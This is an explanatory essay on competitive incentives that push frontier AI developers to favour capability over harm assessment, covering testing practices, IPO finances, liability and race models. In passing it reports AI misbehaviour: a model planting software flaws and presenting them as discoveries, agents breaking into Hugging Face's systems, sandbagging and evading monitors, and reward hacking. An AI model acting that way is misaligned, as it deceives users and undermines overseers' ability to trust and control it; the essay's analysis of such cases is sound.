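# Why frontier AI developers put capability before harm assessment: incentives, history and calls to slow down

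## What are frontier developers, and what does harm assessment ask of them?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. Capability means what a model can do, such as writing software, proving theorems or finding a security flaw in a web browser. Some of these skills can cause damage, either because a person misuses them or because the model takes an action that nobody authorised. Each developer therefore does some harm assessment, meaning any work, before or after release, to find out what damage a model could cause and how likely it is. This work takes engineers, computers and time that could otherwise go into making the next model more capable, and developers mostly decide for themselves how to divide them.

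### Who the developers are

Three American companies lead in late 2026: OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, follow, along with several Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Meta's best model was nine points behind Gemini, and a much cheaper DeepSeek model scored 32. By 13 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). OpenAI released a new flagship model four days later.

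Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta are both listed companies, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes in Meta. SpaceX, which Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) calls a "rocket-and-AI company", first sold shares to the public in June 2026. Anthropic followed in November, pricing its shares at $83 for trading on the Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). It is a public benefit corporation, a company that pledges to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. A separate trust can elect or remove a majority of its board, while seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

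OpenAI has the same legal form but is not listed on a stock market. A recent private funding round valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* (2026). A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls it, according to a passing mention in Pogled.info's Bulgarian article *OpenAI and Anthropic swallowed 52.58% of US venture capital* (2026). Large technology companies also own stakes in both firms. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes these stakes as massive but not controlling, and as hedges on the buyers' own AI work, so some owners are also competitors.

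### One model, from training to monitoring

Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes each stage of the model's development, including the parts that went badly.

Developers first pretrain a model like this on a very large body of text, from which it learns to predict what comes next. For Mythos Preview, the text came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A known flaw is reward hacking, where the model finds a way to score well without doing the task. During training, Anthropic saves copies of the model, called snapshots. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards so that testers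 can see what the model could do without them.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses the model inside the company, often to help build its successor. Anthropic used to let staff use a snapshot of a model as soon as tests during training looked satisfactory. Because Mythos Preview was so much stronger than its predecessors, Anthropic added a 24-hour window in which only a small group could use it in tools that act on the company's own computers. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and trying to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The team found no sign of coherent hostile goals, and wider internal use of an early version began on 24 February 2026.

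The checks made in the 24-hour window missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions, and gives several reasons why they were not caught. The automated tester could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions. Only a few people had access, so they tried fewer kinds of work. The 24-hour limit also led the team to focus on the most blatant failures. More time would have helped with this last problem, and perhaps with rare behaviours that only show up across many transcripts, but it would not by itself have produced a better automated tester.

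Anthropic evaluated the model more thoroughly while using it internally. Trials with human experts take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot. It relied on the automated scores to argue that the final model was no more dangerous in the relevant respects. That argument is reasonable, but it is an inference, because the experts had not tried the final model.

Under Anthropic's own safety policy, specialists write up their assessment findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic released a public version with added safeguards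 two months later, according to UA.News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Monitoring starts during internal use and continues after release. Automated systems read what the model does and flag problems for people to examine. In early versions of Mythos Preview, monitoring found clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002% of monitored outputs. When asked to find vulnerabilities in software, the model had sometimes inserted one and then reported it as a discovery.

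### Where testing competes with capability work

Guarding against harm can be expensive and delay research, and OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is an unusually public example. In July, agents running one of its security evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI began to suspect that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached a dangerous level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The company says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

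In the same document, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. For every five chips doing work that needs monitoring, a sixth chip does the monitoring. Since frontier developers rarely have idle chips, the sixth has to be taken from other work, such as training or serving customers.

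Skilled people are even scarcer. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview took many hundreds of hours of expert time, and the experts who can recognise subtle misbehaviour in a model are often the ones who could improve it. Under OpenAI's new rules, a top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged on the day the company went public that it would have to direct more of its talent towards "double- and triple-checking" its systems.

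A developer could spend freely on all of this and still be unwilling to hold a model back when the results are bad. Being willing to do so requires no sacrifice until a test comes out badly just before a launch, when a rival may be about to release.

Capability work and harm assessment don't always compete. Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times in response to findings from internal monitoring, and a model that takes fewer reckless shortcuts is also a better product. Tests of hacking skill measure both a danger and a selling point. The two conflict most over assessment work that improves nothing a customer would notice, such as a long search for a rare failure or a second assessment of a finished model by outsiders.

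### What harm assessment consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Many evaluations in harm assessment look for dangerous capabilities. The most demanding are uplift trials, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and had experts judge whether the plans were feasible. No participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Automated tests are cheaper, but they become less informative once models get top scores or have seen the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws and added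 expert-led attempts to attack a hardened browser and operating system.

Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks, along with a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. With production safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol took that chance in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The difference is large, but the tests covered only one kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI chose because it already knew about it. A model may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested, a problem that mostly doesn't affect tests of skill. From measurements inside Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural suite.

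In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model fail. Anthropic pays workers through outside data companies to do this and offers bounties to those who find ways around its safeguards. Developers now automate part of the work by using models to attack other models. The usual aim is to find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that gets a model to do what its training should prevent. When tested on OpenAI's own collection of jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

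Outside organisations also test frontier models. METR, a non-profit that measures how much work AI systems can do alone, examined Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and government organisations tested Mythos Preview. But the developer decides what outside testers can examine and for how long. Anthropic also ran most evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the two models.

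A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Cards have become so long that the forum review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) treats 200-odd pages as routine. System cards are the main public evidence about harm assessment, and the companies that write them also sell the models.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy that ties levels of dangerous capability, called capability thresholds, to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only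 a general goal. Crossing the threshold can restrict development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns "significant help" to groups trying to make novel ones. The company concedes in the Mythos Preview card that, on a very literal reading, many existing models already give such help. It applied a stricter reading (something close to constant access to a world-leading expert), found that the model fell short, and announced that it would probably revise the wording to match. The stricter reading may well be the sensible one, but Anthropic wrote the threshold itself and decided how to interpret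 it when it already had a finished model.

### Assessing, reducing, delaying

Public debate tends to conflate three things a developer can do about harm. A developer can assess the harm by finding out how bad it might be. It can reduce the harm by training the model to refuse, filtering requests, restricting access or monitoring use. It can also delay, which provides time to assess or reduce the harm but does neither by itself.

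With Astra, OpenAI did all three within four weeks. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It then tested Astra further, tightened isolation and monitoring, delayed parts of development and release, and began releasing it on 3 September.

A harm assessment does not always determine whether or when a model is released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day Astra was released, reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to, Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without setting off OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI released it despite these results, reasoning that they came from tests in which people told the model to evade detection, and that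 Astra broke security rules less often overall. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release although, by its own account, its safety policy did not require that. A company may also postpone a launch for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a shortage of chips.

A developer can publish a long system card without having been willing to stop, and can release a model late without having used the time to test it.

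### The claim under examination

The claim is that incentives lead frontier developers to assess harms less, or act less on the results, than they or the public would choose if their rivals were held to the same standard.

It compares what a developer does when competitors are free to do as they like with what the same developer would do under a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once by law or enforceable agreement. It does not require bad faith. A company might sincerely want three months of testing, settle for three weeks because a rival will not wait, and welcome a rule that gave everyone three months. The words "or the public" add a second standard, which may well be higher, since a developer can be content with its own testing while the people a failure would harm are not. The words "or to act on it less" cover a developer that tests thoroughly but releases regardless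 of what it finds.

Nobody can observe the comparison directly, because no common rule of this kind has yet bound all the frontier developers. Companies' public statements help only a little. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic calls it "alarming" that the world seems headed for superhuman systems without stronger mechanisms to ensure safety across the industry. A developer would say this if the claim were true, but it might also say it if it wanted rules that suited it.

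Developers' conduct is better evidence, and some of it could count against the claim. If developers tested for as long when a rival was a week from launching as when they had a comfortable lead, competition would not be affecting testing as the claim supposes. The same would be true if a company repeatedly held back, at real expense and for as long as its own findings warranted, while its rivals carried on. Amodei promised something like this at the flotation, when he said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." If Anthropic kept that promise while losing customers to a faster rival, that would be serious evidence against the claim. Competition could also increase testing if customers paid enough for well-tested models.

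The claim could also be wrong if developers test little because they believe the danger is small, or because nobody yet knows how to test for it, as with the long working sessions that Anthropic's automated tester could not imitate. A rule binding every rival would then change little, at least until beliefs or methods improved. Assessing the claim therefore means asking, for each shortened or inadequate test, whether the developer would have done it differently if its competitors had also had to wait.

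## What does a developer gain by moving first, and who bears the harm?

Until 26 October 2026, outsiders could mostly only guess what a delay would cost a frontier developer. On that day Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. The prospectus is better evidence than an interview or a blog post, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. But it is slanted, because lawyers include every risk they can think of so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) counts 94 pages of risk factors out of 335. The accounts and contracts deserve more weight than these warnings, since Anthropic can warn of an event without saying how likely it is.

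### Revenue that follows the newest model

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about fourteen times what it was a year earlier, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the third quarter alone at $16.96 billion. Nearly all of this revenue comes from selling access to AI models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue. In a draft of the prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic said new models drove customers' usage and called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

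The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A company that replaces its models every few months and moves its customers to each replacement will earn most of its money from new models, even if customers hardly notice a change. Sales during a period when a rival has the stronger product would be better evidence, and the third quarter comes close to being such a period. Quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% to about 47%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the drop with people disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, though he also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer quarter. If he is right, falling behind slowed growth, but growth of about 47% in three months is hard to reconcile with the idea that a short lag is ruinous.

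Being ahead doesn't last long either, as Google found when it lost the top place on the Artificial Analysis index in November. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the closed ones by only about four months, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI that Yeni Şafak cites. Customers still pay heavily for the best. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic captured nearly two-thirds of the spending. A developer that finishes a model and then tests it for six more weeks gives up about a third of the four months in which nobody can download an equivalent. (This assumes that the makers of open models keep to their own timetable whatever the developer does.)

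### What a six-week delay costs

Suppose Anthropic holds a finished model back for six weeks of further testing. Its revenue of $16.3 billion over 26 weeks is about $627 million a week. If 80% of that comes from models under six months old, those models earn about $0.5 billion a week, or $3 billion in six weeks. At the third quarter's pace, they would earn $6.3 billion in six weeks.

During the delay, customers would keep paying for the current model, which may be only a few months old. Anthropic would therefore lose only the extra sales the new model would have made, not $3 billion of revenue. If the new model would have raised weekly revenue by a tenth, the loss would be about $0.4 billion. Anthropic may recover some of that later, when customers start projects they had postponed.

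But a delay could also cost more than $3 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch point out that many customers have no long-term contract, and five of them supplied about a quarter of revenue in the nine months to September. If customers worth a tenth of third-quarter revenue left for a rival during the six weeks and stayed away for a year, Anthropic would lose about $6.8 billion. It would also lose any future growth in their spending. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, the retention figure in the prospectus means that a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spends roughly $900. The cost of waiting therefore depends heavily on whether a rival launches something better in the same few weeks, and a developer usually has to decide whether to wait before it knows if that will happen.

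### Investors, chip contracts and staff

Investors have more money at stake in a launch than customers do. Anthropic was worth around $380 billion in April 2026. In November, at the offer price, it was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding and $1.5 trillion counting those it may still have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). One per cent of $1.5 trillion is $15 billion, five times the sales in the six-week example. An executive who thinks a delay would lower the share price by even 1 per cent has more reason to worry about shareholders than about lost sales.

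Valuations can move by much more than that. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company disclosed some of its finances. Slower growth was probably only part of the reason, because technology shares were falling generally. The Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

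Raising money can also make waiting easier, because a company with enough in the bank doesn't need to rush out a model to pay its wages. Anthropic, for example, had raised about $141 billion by the time it filed, and Mowshowitz notes that it still had $131 billion left. The share sale and a private placement brought in another $107 billion.

Anthropic has very large bills for computing power. Developers book chips and data centres years ahead, before they know how many customers they will have. Yeni Şafak counts at least $417 billion in Anthropic commitments since late 2025, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half. The New York Times reached $807 billion by including contracts that Anthropic can cancel, and Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion. The $69.8 billion due within twelve months is a better guide to the pressure to release than any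 of these totals. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over the same period. It could cover a shortfall from its savings for a while, but it has signed contracts that make sense only if sales keep growing fast.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, one of the contracts commits Anthropic to paying a competitor, SpaceX's AI business, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is ready, which Anthropic expects in December. At that rate, Anthropic would owe about $4.3 billion over six weeks, whether or not it launches anything. From 2027, it can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice.

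Booking too little computing power is also expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* attributes mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its longer contracts. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, because customers pay by use while many of its costs are fixed. Still, a developer that delays a model can use the chips to serve customers with the old model, train the next one, or test the one it is holding back. The contracts commit Anthropic to having something that sells well over the next few years, but they have little bearing on whether it must launch this month.

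The evidence on recruitment is thinner. Anthropic told investors that it has to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive AI talent and safety. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, while most existing shareholders must keep their remaining shares for up to 180 days. During that time, the people who build and test the models have a personal interest in the share price. Ambitious researchers may also prefer to work with the strongest models, which would help a leading developer stay ahead. But caution attracts people too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted it was developing AI safely.

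### Models that speed up the next model

In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Financial Express. Mowshowitz thinks the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is to "close the loop" by having models do the research that produces their successors. He says Anthropic tells investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

The value of giving staff early access to a new model depends on how much faster they work with it. If the model makes research *s* times as fast, and the developer keeps it from its researchers for *D* weeks, making up the lost work takes *D* × (*s* − 1) / *s* weeks. With a six-week delay, the successor arrives one week late if the model makes research 20% faster, and three weeks late if it doubles the speed. Claude's share of the code does not measure *s*, because research involves much more than writing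 code and somebody has to check what the model wrote.

A developer loses research time only when it delays internal deployment. If it withholds a model from customers but lets its staff use it, it loses only sales. The pressure therefore falls on checks before internal use, such as Anthropic's 24-hour window for Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders notice a late launch but rarely learn how long a developer waited before giving a model to its own engineers. The pressure also grows with *s*, so it is greatest for the models best able to act without supervision.

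Anthropic warns in its prospectus that using AI in its own research may cause capabilities "to advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that flaws could pass from one model into the next and be hard to find or fix. The same speed-up could also help harm assessment, since models now do some of Anthropic's safety research. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, could undermine that research.

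Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research to safety in a sample week in July, Wang and Soni report. That figure covers only one week and leaves out people's time, and much safety work needs people more than chips. Still, it suggests that most of any extra research will go into capability unless safety's share rises.

Anthropic also warns investors that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits, Yeni Şafak reports. This is close to the claim that competition discourages harm assessment, and it appears in a filing for which the company is legally answerable. Anthropic does not say there that it has ever cut a test short for this reason. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

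### When the damage exceeds what the firm can pay

A developer that releases a model early collects the extra revenue, while much of any resulting harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call such harm an externality. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders and ignores its risks to everyone else. This complaint is partly unfair, because a prospectus exists to inform investors. But the prospectus does show which risks a company has to consider when it makes decisions purely as a business.

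Courts can make a company pay for harm to others, but only up to what the company has. A firm worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it. Shareholders ordinarily lose no more than their investment.

This affects decisions about testing. Suppose six more weeks of testing would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in two thousand (an invented number, since nobody knows the real one). On average, that spares the world $5 billion of damage. The firm can lose at most $1 trillion, so the same tests are worth only $0.5 billion to its shareholders. If the delay costs the firm $3 billion, the public would want it to wait and the shareholders would not. The case for waiting is somewhat stronger than this comparison implies, because part of the firm's $3 billion would go to rivals and so wouldn't be a loss to the public, but customers would also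 have to wait for a better product.

A tenth is also generous. Most of an AI company's market value comes from the profits investors hope it will make, and they would have much less hope for a company that had just caused $10 trillion of damage. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, $131.8 billion at the end of September, would cover 1.3% of that damage, and its chip suppliers might be claiming the same money.

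A developer with no rivals would face the same limit on what it could lose, so it would still test less than the public wanted. A common rule that only kept developers from undercutting one another would therefore not be enough to meet the public's standard. The rule would have to base the amount of testing on the damage to everyone, including the part that no developer could pay for.

Liability works much better for smaller harms. If an AI agent wipes a client's records and a court makes the developer pay for the $50 million loss, finding the fault beforehand would have saved the developer that money. A developer that expects to pay for such losses has as much reason as its client to look for faults. Even the possibility of a lawsuit can help, because a company's lawyers will ask about its tests before a launch.

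Liability works less well when nobody can prove who caused the harm. A criminal may have used the model, or may have been able to get the same help from three other models. Liability can also make developers less open. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A developer that expects this has a reason to write down less of what its testers find. Courts could encourage openness by treating a thorough, published assessment as evidence of reasonable care.

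Insurance could fill part of the gap. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has good reason to inspect a developer's work, charge careless developers more, and require certain tests before covering a release. Its money also adds to the developer's, so victims can recover more. But CBS News quotes Anthropic as warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers set their prices largely from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Insurance is therefore most useful for accidents too big for one company to cover but small enough for many insurers to share. A law requiring a minimum amount of cover would raise the limit on what developers pay but not remove it.

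### Which harms customers pay a developer to find

Anthropic's leaders argue that being careful is good business. Amodei has said that companies want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). In its draft prospectus, the company said it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. Businesses won't give an AI agent access to their accounts if they don't trust it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), investment analyst Trevor Noren argues that the immediate question for investors is how misbehaving models would affect Anthropic's ability to grow.

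Anthropic's success with businesses fits this argument. In September 2026 it had more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. But Claude also became much more capable over that year, which may be why the customers came. The evidence would be stronger if some of them had paid extra for a model that was better tested but no more capable. In the same draft, Anthropic described the returns on its safety spending as unclear.

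Holding a model back can improve a company's reputation. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, Nolan (2026) suggested in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the decision could benefit the company in the long run. Restraint can also lose customers. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using them. The company now warns investors that the dispute could deter other buyers. The dispute was over permitted uses, so it is weak evidence about whether customers object to longer testing, but a very large customer did punish a developer for setting limits.

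Fear of regulation also gives developers a reason to be careful, though a weaker one than it may seem. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic. Anthropic therefore has a reason to want careful rivals, and so to favour a common rule. But it could test thoroughly and still suffer for someone else's accident, so it gains less from its own testing.

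Customer pressure gives a developer the most reason to look for faults that customers encounter often and can trace to the model. Early versions of Mythos Preview, for example, sometimes planted flaws in software and then presented them as discoveries. A customer who caught this might well cancel, so the developer gains by finding the problem first. Training that stops this behavior also improves the product, so no regulator has to demand it.

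A developer has less commercial reason to prevent harm when the victims are not its customers. Criminals might, for example, use a model to break into a hospital that has never bought anything from the developer. Bad publicity, lawsuits and regulators can still make the developer care if someone finds out which model the criminals used.

Some harms build up slowly, and customers may have little interest in hearing about them. One of Chakravorti's examples is a Polish doctor whose skills declined because of over-reliance on an algorithm. He finds that the prospectus mentions over-reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. An employer that saves money by having staff rely on a model gains little, at least at first, from learning that those staff are getting worse at their jobs.

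Developers have the least commercial reason to investigate rare catastrophes. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing one each year, ten years will pass without any catastrophe about 99% of the time. Over those ten years, a developer that spent heavily to halve the risk would probably look the same as one that did nothing, except for its higher costs and later releases. Customers and investors could tell the two apart only if they had test results that they trusted and could compare, and at present developers mostly choose and run the tests themselves. This discourages work like Anthropic's biology uplift trial with Mythos Preview, since hardly any customer would have noticed if the company had made the trial half as long.

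## Why would companies that fear a disaster race anyway?

A large enough catastrophe would ruin the developer that caused it along with everyone else, so even a company that cared only about its own survival would have some reason to test carefully. Several people who run AI companies have said publicly that they fear such a catastrophe, yet they keep building. Most attempts to explain this use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

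### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose companies A and B each have a nearly finished model and can either test it fully or launch it early. The table ranks the outcomes for each company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first.

| | B tests fully | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A launches early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

These rankings already include the companies' fear of a disaster. Both prefer two careful launches (3) to two hasty ones (2), because haste makes a disaster more likely. But if B tests fully, A does better by launching early, since it wins the market and gets 4 instead of 3. If B launches early, A also does better by launching early, because otherwise it loses the market and still faces the danger from B's model. B reasons the same way, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. Both would therefore gladly sign a binding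 rule that made them test fully.

Fear doesn't prevent this, because A's caution protects A only from its own model. A firm deciding whether to invest usually does well to wait when it faces a large, uncertain loss, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that waiting is worth almost nothing to a firm that will also suffer from its rival's failure.

The result depends heavily on the 4 in the table. Suppose both companies fear a disaster so much that launching early against a careful rival is worth only 2.5 to each of them. Each then prefers to test if the other tests, and to launch early if the other launches early. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. The companies no longer need a penalty to make them careful, but each needs good reason to believe that the other will be careful too.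 Executives who sincerely fear a disaster may well be in a stag hunt. An outsider can't easily tell which game they are in, because companies that distrust each other launch early in both.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma on other grounds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. The paper argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The table leaves out this last effect because B's choice is fixed in it, whatever A does. If B copied A, A would be choosing between 3 and 2, so it would test. The objection is stronger when B can see what A is doing in time to copy it, which is much easier with a launch date than with the length of a private test.

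### How much safety a lead can buy

In the table, the companies are equals and each chooses between only two levels of care. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model without either restriction. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

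In the paper's model, a team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The paper calls *e* "enmity", meaning how bad losing is compared with a disaster. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The more a company fears disaster, the lower its *e*. A company that values its own success at 10, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −90 has an *e* of only 0.1, because losing is 10 points worse than winning and a disaster is 100 points worse.

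Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The paper says how much safety the leader will choose and gives the reason in words. The algebra behind it is short:

- If the runner-up lets the leader win, the leader's project succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up then gets 1 − *e*. On average it gets *s*(1 − *e*).
- To win instead, the runner-up has to close the gap by taking less care than the leader, at a level just below *s* − Δ. If its project succeeds it gets 1, so on average it gets just under *s* − Δ.
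- Overtaking therefore pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

According to the paper's formula, the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is Δ/*e*. The runner-up would overtake it if it took more care, and taking less would add to the danger without gaining the leader anything. When Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

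With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2 without risking being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4. A team with *e* = 1 would prefer that almost 40% chance of success to a rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it. If *e* = 0.4, the leader can choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The runner-up then stays behind, because it gets 0.3 by letting the leader win and slightly less by overtaking. Once *e* falls to 0.2, the same lead is enough for complete safety.

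The runner-up's *e* limits how cautious the leader can be. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same *e*, so this doesn't show in their results, but it helps explain why companies that fear a disaster still race. Even a leader that dreads a disaster must cut its precautions if the company behind it hates losing more than it fears a disaster.

The leader's safety level is Δ/*e* only in the best case. The model has other equilibria (sets of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice) where the runner-up takes so little care that the leader has to cut safety further to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.4, the leader's safety can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, so the chance of disaster is between 50% and 80%.

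In the model, the race is most dangerous when leads are narrow. In the autumn of 2026, the best AI systems from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were within two points of one another on the Artificial Analysis index, though nobody can convert benchmark scores into Δ.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2 and *e* = 1, so capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

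| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

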